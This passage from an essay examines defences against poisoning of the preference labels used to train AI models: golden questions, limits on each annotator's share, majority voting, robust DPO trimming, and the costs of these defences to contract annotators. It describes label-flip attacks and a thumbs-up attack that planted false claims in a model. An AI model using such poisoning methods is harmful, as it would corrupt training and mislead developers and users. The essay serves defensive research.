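A company can also include pairs for which it already knows the better answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these pairs should have a nearly certain answer and look just like the others. The company can't judge an annotator's effort from a pair on which people would split evenly, and if a pair looks unusual, annotators may take care over that one alone.

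They used a reward model to choose the questions, picking the pairs on which it was most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They suggest that experts then check the selection. This check helps guard against poisoning, because a reward model trained on false labels could be confident about the wrong answer.

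The researchers tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. Half the participants saw test questions that looked ordinary, while the other half saw the same questions with an instruction to select a particular answer.

| Type of test question | Accuracy on other pairs: passed both tests | Accuracy on other pairs: failed at least one |
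|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless participants by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the obvious ones. With 45 people in each group and only seven other pairs per person, that four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that known-answer questions work than that disguising them helps.

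Liu and colleagues also analyse a contract that pays annotators a bonus for passing, assuming that annotators know the rule. More test questions make the result more accurate, but they also let annotators aim closer to the pass mark with little risk of missing it. As a result, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half. If annotators didn't adjust their effort, it would shrink exponentially.

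The paper recommends using between a few tens and about a hundred questions, partly because earlier research has shown that annotators can attack a system that uses too few questions.

Both 2025 papers treat a bad annotator as someone who saves effort by choosing at random. Neither tested people who read carefully and then mislabelled one subject on purpose. The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random or picking the worst answer would probably have failed many of these checks, but it's much less clear that the checks would catch an attacker with a narrow aim.

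### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay safe even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. People can choose a key at random, share it with only a few others and change it if it leaks, none of which is easy to do with a whole design.

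By this standard, most facts about the policy are poor secrets, because thousands of annotators see its answers and the company eventually shows them to the public. A safety measure that depended on nobody recognising a new checkpoint would fail on the day of release.

Known-answer questions do much better. Participants in the Prolific experiment knew from the task description that it contained a check resembling the other questions, but not which pairs were the check. The design was public and the choice of pairs served as the key, which the researchers could have changed for every participant.

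The guidance to OpenAI's reviewers fits the principle badly. The signs of AI use are part of the design, every reviewer has to know them, and the document has already reached a journalist. A supplier can't replace the signs as easily as a test question, because the signs depend on how AI models write.

Defenders of secrecy usually reply that it needn't be perfect to be useful. If a model's name is hidden, an attacker has to build a classifier, cast more votes or accept mistakes, each of which takes time or makes the attacker easier to notice. Kerckhoffs was writing about armies, which could study a captured cipher for months, whereas an annoyed contractor may give up much sooner.

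The leaderboard results support this reply, since hiding names reduced the attackers' gains even though they could still vote. The argument is weaker for training labels. The contractor who spoke to Cox used only the answers on the screen, so no amount of secrecy about the model would have made that sabotage harder. Secrecy seems worth having where it is easy to maintain, as with version numbers. It becomes dangerous if a company relies on it and skips a defence that would work against someone who knew the whole system.

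### Limits on one person's influence

Limiting the number of labels each person can provide works regardless of what that person knows, because flipping one label can change the gradient by only a limited amount, at least in the log-linear policies that Yang and colleagues studied.

Capping each annotator's share of the data costs money because the company has to recruit and train more people. About 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of Anthropic's early data. With a cap of 1% each, that portion would have required at least 80 people, and each would have had less practice. Meta's 3% limit applies to characters rather than annotators, and is meant to keep the conversations varied.

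With ordinary users, a cap works only as well as the company can tell people apart, because someone who opens 50 accounts gets 50 allowances.

### Several labels for each pair

Majority voting protects clear cases much better than contested ones. Suppose attackers supply 4% of all labels and always choose the answer that fewer honest people prefer. The table gives the probability that the final label favours the answer that more honest people prefer.

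| Honest people who prefer the popular answer | Labels per pair | No attackers | 4% attackers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One | 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 points |
| 99% | Majority of three | 99.97% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |
| 70% | One | 70.0% | 67.2% | 2.8 points |
| 70% | Majority of three | 78.4% | 74.8% | 3.6 points |

When three people label each pair and one is an attacker, the two honest labelers almost always outvote the attacker on a clear pair, but they often split on a contested one, which lets the attacker decide the result. Compared with one label per pair, three labels therefore give attackers with a fixed share of the workforce slightly more influence over contested pairs, though the popular answer still wins more often.

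The company could discard contested pairs, as Meta does for image generation, or discard annotators who contradict themselves, but this can change what the model learns even when nobody is attacking. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

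Consistency is also an imperfect sign of quality. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they will disagree even if each is perfectly consistent.

### Looking for damage before release

A company can examine the labels before training on them. Meta's team compares the chosen answers with the rejected ones by counting features such as length, emojis and stock phrases. If annotators were systematically rewarding longer answers, this comparison should show it, whether they were attackers or just liked long answers. It would miss a bias toward any feature the team hadn't thought to count.

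Tests of the finished model have the same limitation. A developer could have found the false claims that the thumbs-up attack planted in Zephyr only by asking about them.

Comparing two measurements can reveal problems that neither would show alone. For Meta's failed version 12, the reward model preferred the new answers on 70.7% of prompts from users but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two as a warning. But version 12 still reached the A/B test, where it proved worse with real users. Testing on a limited group contained the damage, but that group used the worse model for a week.

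### Training that tolerates false labels

Yang and colleagues tried to limit the damage during training. Their October 2026 method, Trim-K, scores each pair by how far flipping its label could shift the gradient. The developer can calculate this score without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K then removes the K highest-scoring pairs, where K is the largest number of flipped labels the developer expects.

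A softer version keeps every pair but gives the riskiest ones less weight. In the main experiment, the top-ranked pair kept about 9% of its normal weight, and the weights rose smoothly to almost 100% at rank 48,000. Either version can include a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The researchers tested these methods on the same 160,000 Reddit pairs they used for their label-flip attacks, with 30% of labels flipped. The table gives the distance from a policy trained on honest labels with ordinary DPO, so lower is better. In the column with no attack, the developer knows there are no false labels and trims nothing. WDPO is an earlier method, designed for cases where the people who supply the ratings differ from the people who will use the model.

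| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Against the targeted attack, the penalty accounted for most of the reduction in distance from the honest policy, cutting it from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming lowered it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO had the smallest distance, 0.103, but it was almost as far from the honest policy when there was no attack. These methods resist false labels largely by learning less from all labels, including the honest ones.

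The penalty makes things worse when the attack is small. On the three smaller datasets, with 5% of the labels flipped, every method with the penalty ended up at least twice as far from the honest policy as ordinary DPO. With 20% flipped, the penalised methods did better than ordinary DPO on all three. One annotator seldom supplies even 5% of the labels, so a developer who expected only lone saboteurs would do more harm by using this defence than the saboteurs could.

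The method has a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible set of up to K flips, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The guarantee doesn't cover more than K flips, and it assumes a log-linear policy whose parameters stay within a limited region and a set of false labels that doesn't change during training.

Even where it applies, the guarantee gives little reason to trim. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores and d the highest score left after trimming. Using the scores alone, the developer can be sure that trimming and the attack together shift the gradient by no more than

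(Kd + S)/N + Kd/(N − K).

The same reasoning gives ordinary DPO a limit of S/N, which is never larger than the limit for trimming. Yang and colleagues don't claim that their guarantee ranks the methods, so the evidence for trimming comes from the experiments.

In the experiments with 20% of labels flipped, trimming with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO for every value of K the researchers tried, from 0% to 32% of the data. They also tested a small neural network with eight hidden units, for which the guarantee doesn't hold. Under a targeted attack on 30% of labels, the distance was 0.213 with ordinary DPO, 0.115 with trimming and the penalty, and 0.297 with trimming alone.

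Every test used one fixed dataset. In a live training loop, false labels that got past the defence would change the answers in the next round, and the attacker could choose new labels to flip after reading those answers.

### Costs to annotators

Annotators who lack context are likely to judge worse. A contractor who can't see the summary of a user's past chats may mark down a reply that suited that user well. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research showing that people often form preferences on the spot, using whatever cues seem relevant. If a company hides a useful cue, raters may rely more on the wording or order of the answers. We infer this from research on surveys and decisions, as Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test hidden context in their own analysis.

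Workers also find it hard to meet standards that nobody explains. In the Communications Workers of America survey, only 14% said the measures they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. One fact-checker guessed that three quarters of poor or unusable work was due to poor instructions. If anything like that is true, a company that explained its rules better might gain more good labels than it lost to people who exploited the rules.

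Contractors who aren't told why they are suspected of using AI will find it hard to answer a mistaken accusation. One contractor showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor admitted using AI, but an innocent person with the same letter wouldn't know what to dispute. Mercor, the supplier that employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI. Cox doesn't report how often reviewers are wrong. If they wrongly accused 1% of 10,000 honest contractors, 100 people could lose their work.

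In the survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said the platform gives few reasons "in order to prevent scammers". A former Outlier worker described a three-month suspension that had no formal appeal process and ended only when a manager intervened. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The figures cover many kinds of data work, and most of these suspensions probably had nothing to do with poisoning.

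Companies could reduce this harm without giving away their test questions. A supplier could tell a worker which kind of rule they had broken and let someone outside the original review examine the evidence. The supplier would have to reveal a little more about its checks, but it would also learn how often its reviewers make mistakes.

### Costs to everyone else

When a company hides how it collects preferences, outsiders can't check the process. Nondisclosure agreements discourage contractors from describing their work, and the public knows about OpenAI's instructions to reviewers only because 404 Media obtained them.

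The value of secrecy is hard for outsiders to judge. A company may know whether hiding model versions or delaying releases has ever stopped an attack, but outsiders can't distinguish a company that has stopped one from a company that was never attacked or didn't notice. Companies could let outsiders examine the defences that don't depend on secrecy, since an attacker who knew the details would still face the same limits. For example, they could publish the largest share of labels that one person may supply, the number of people who label each pair, and how often a second reviewer overturns an accusation.
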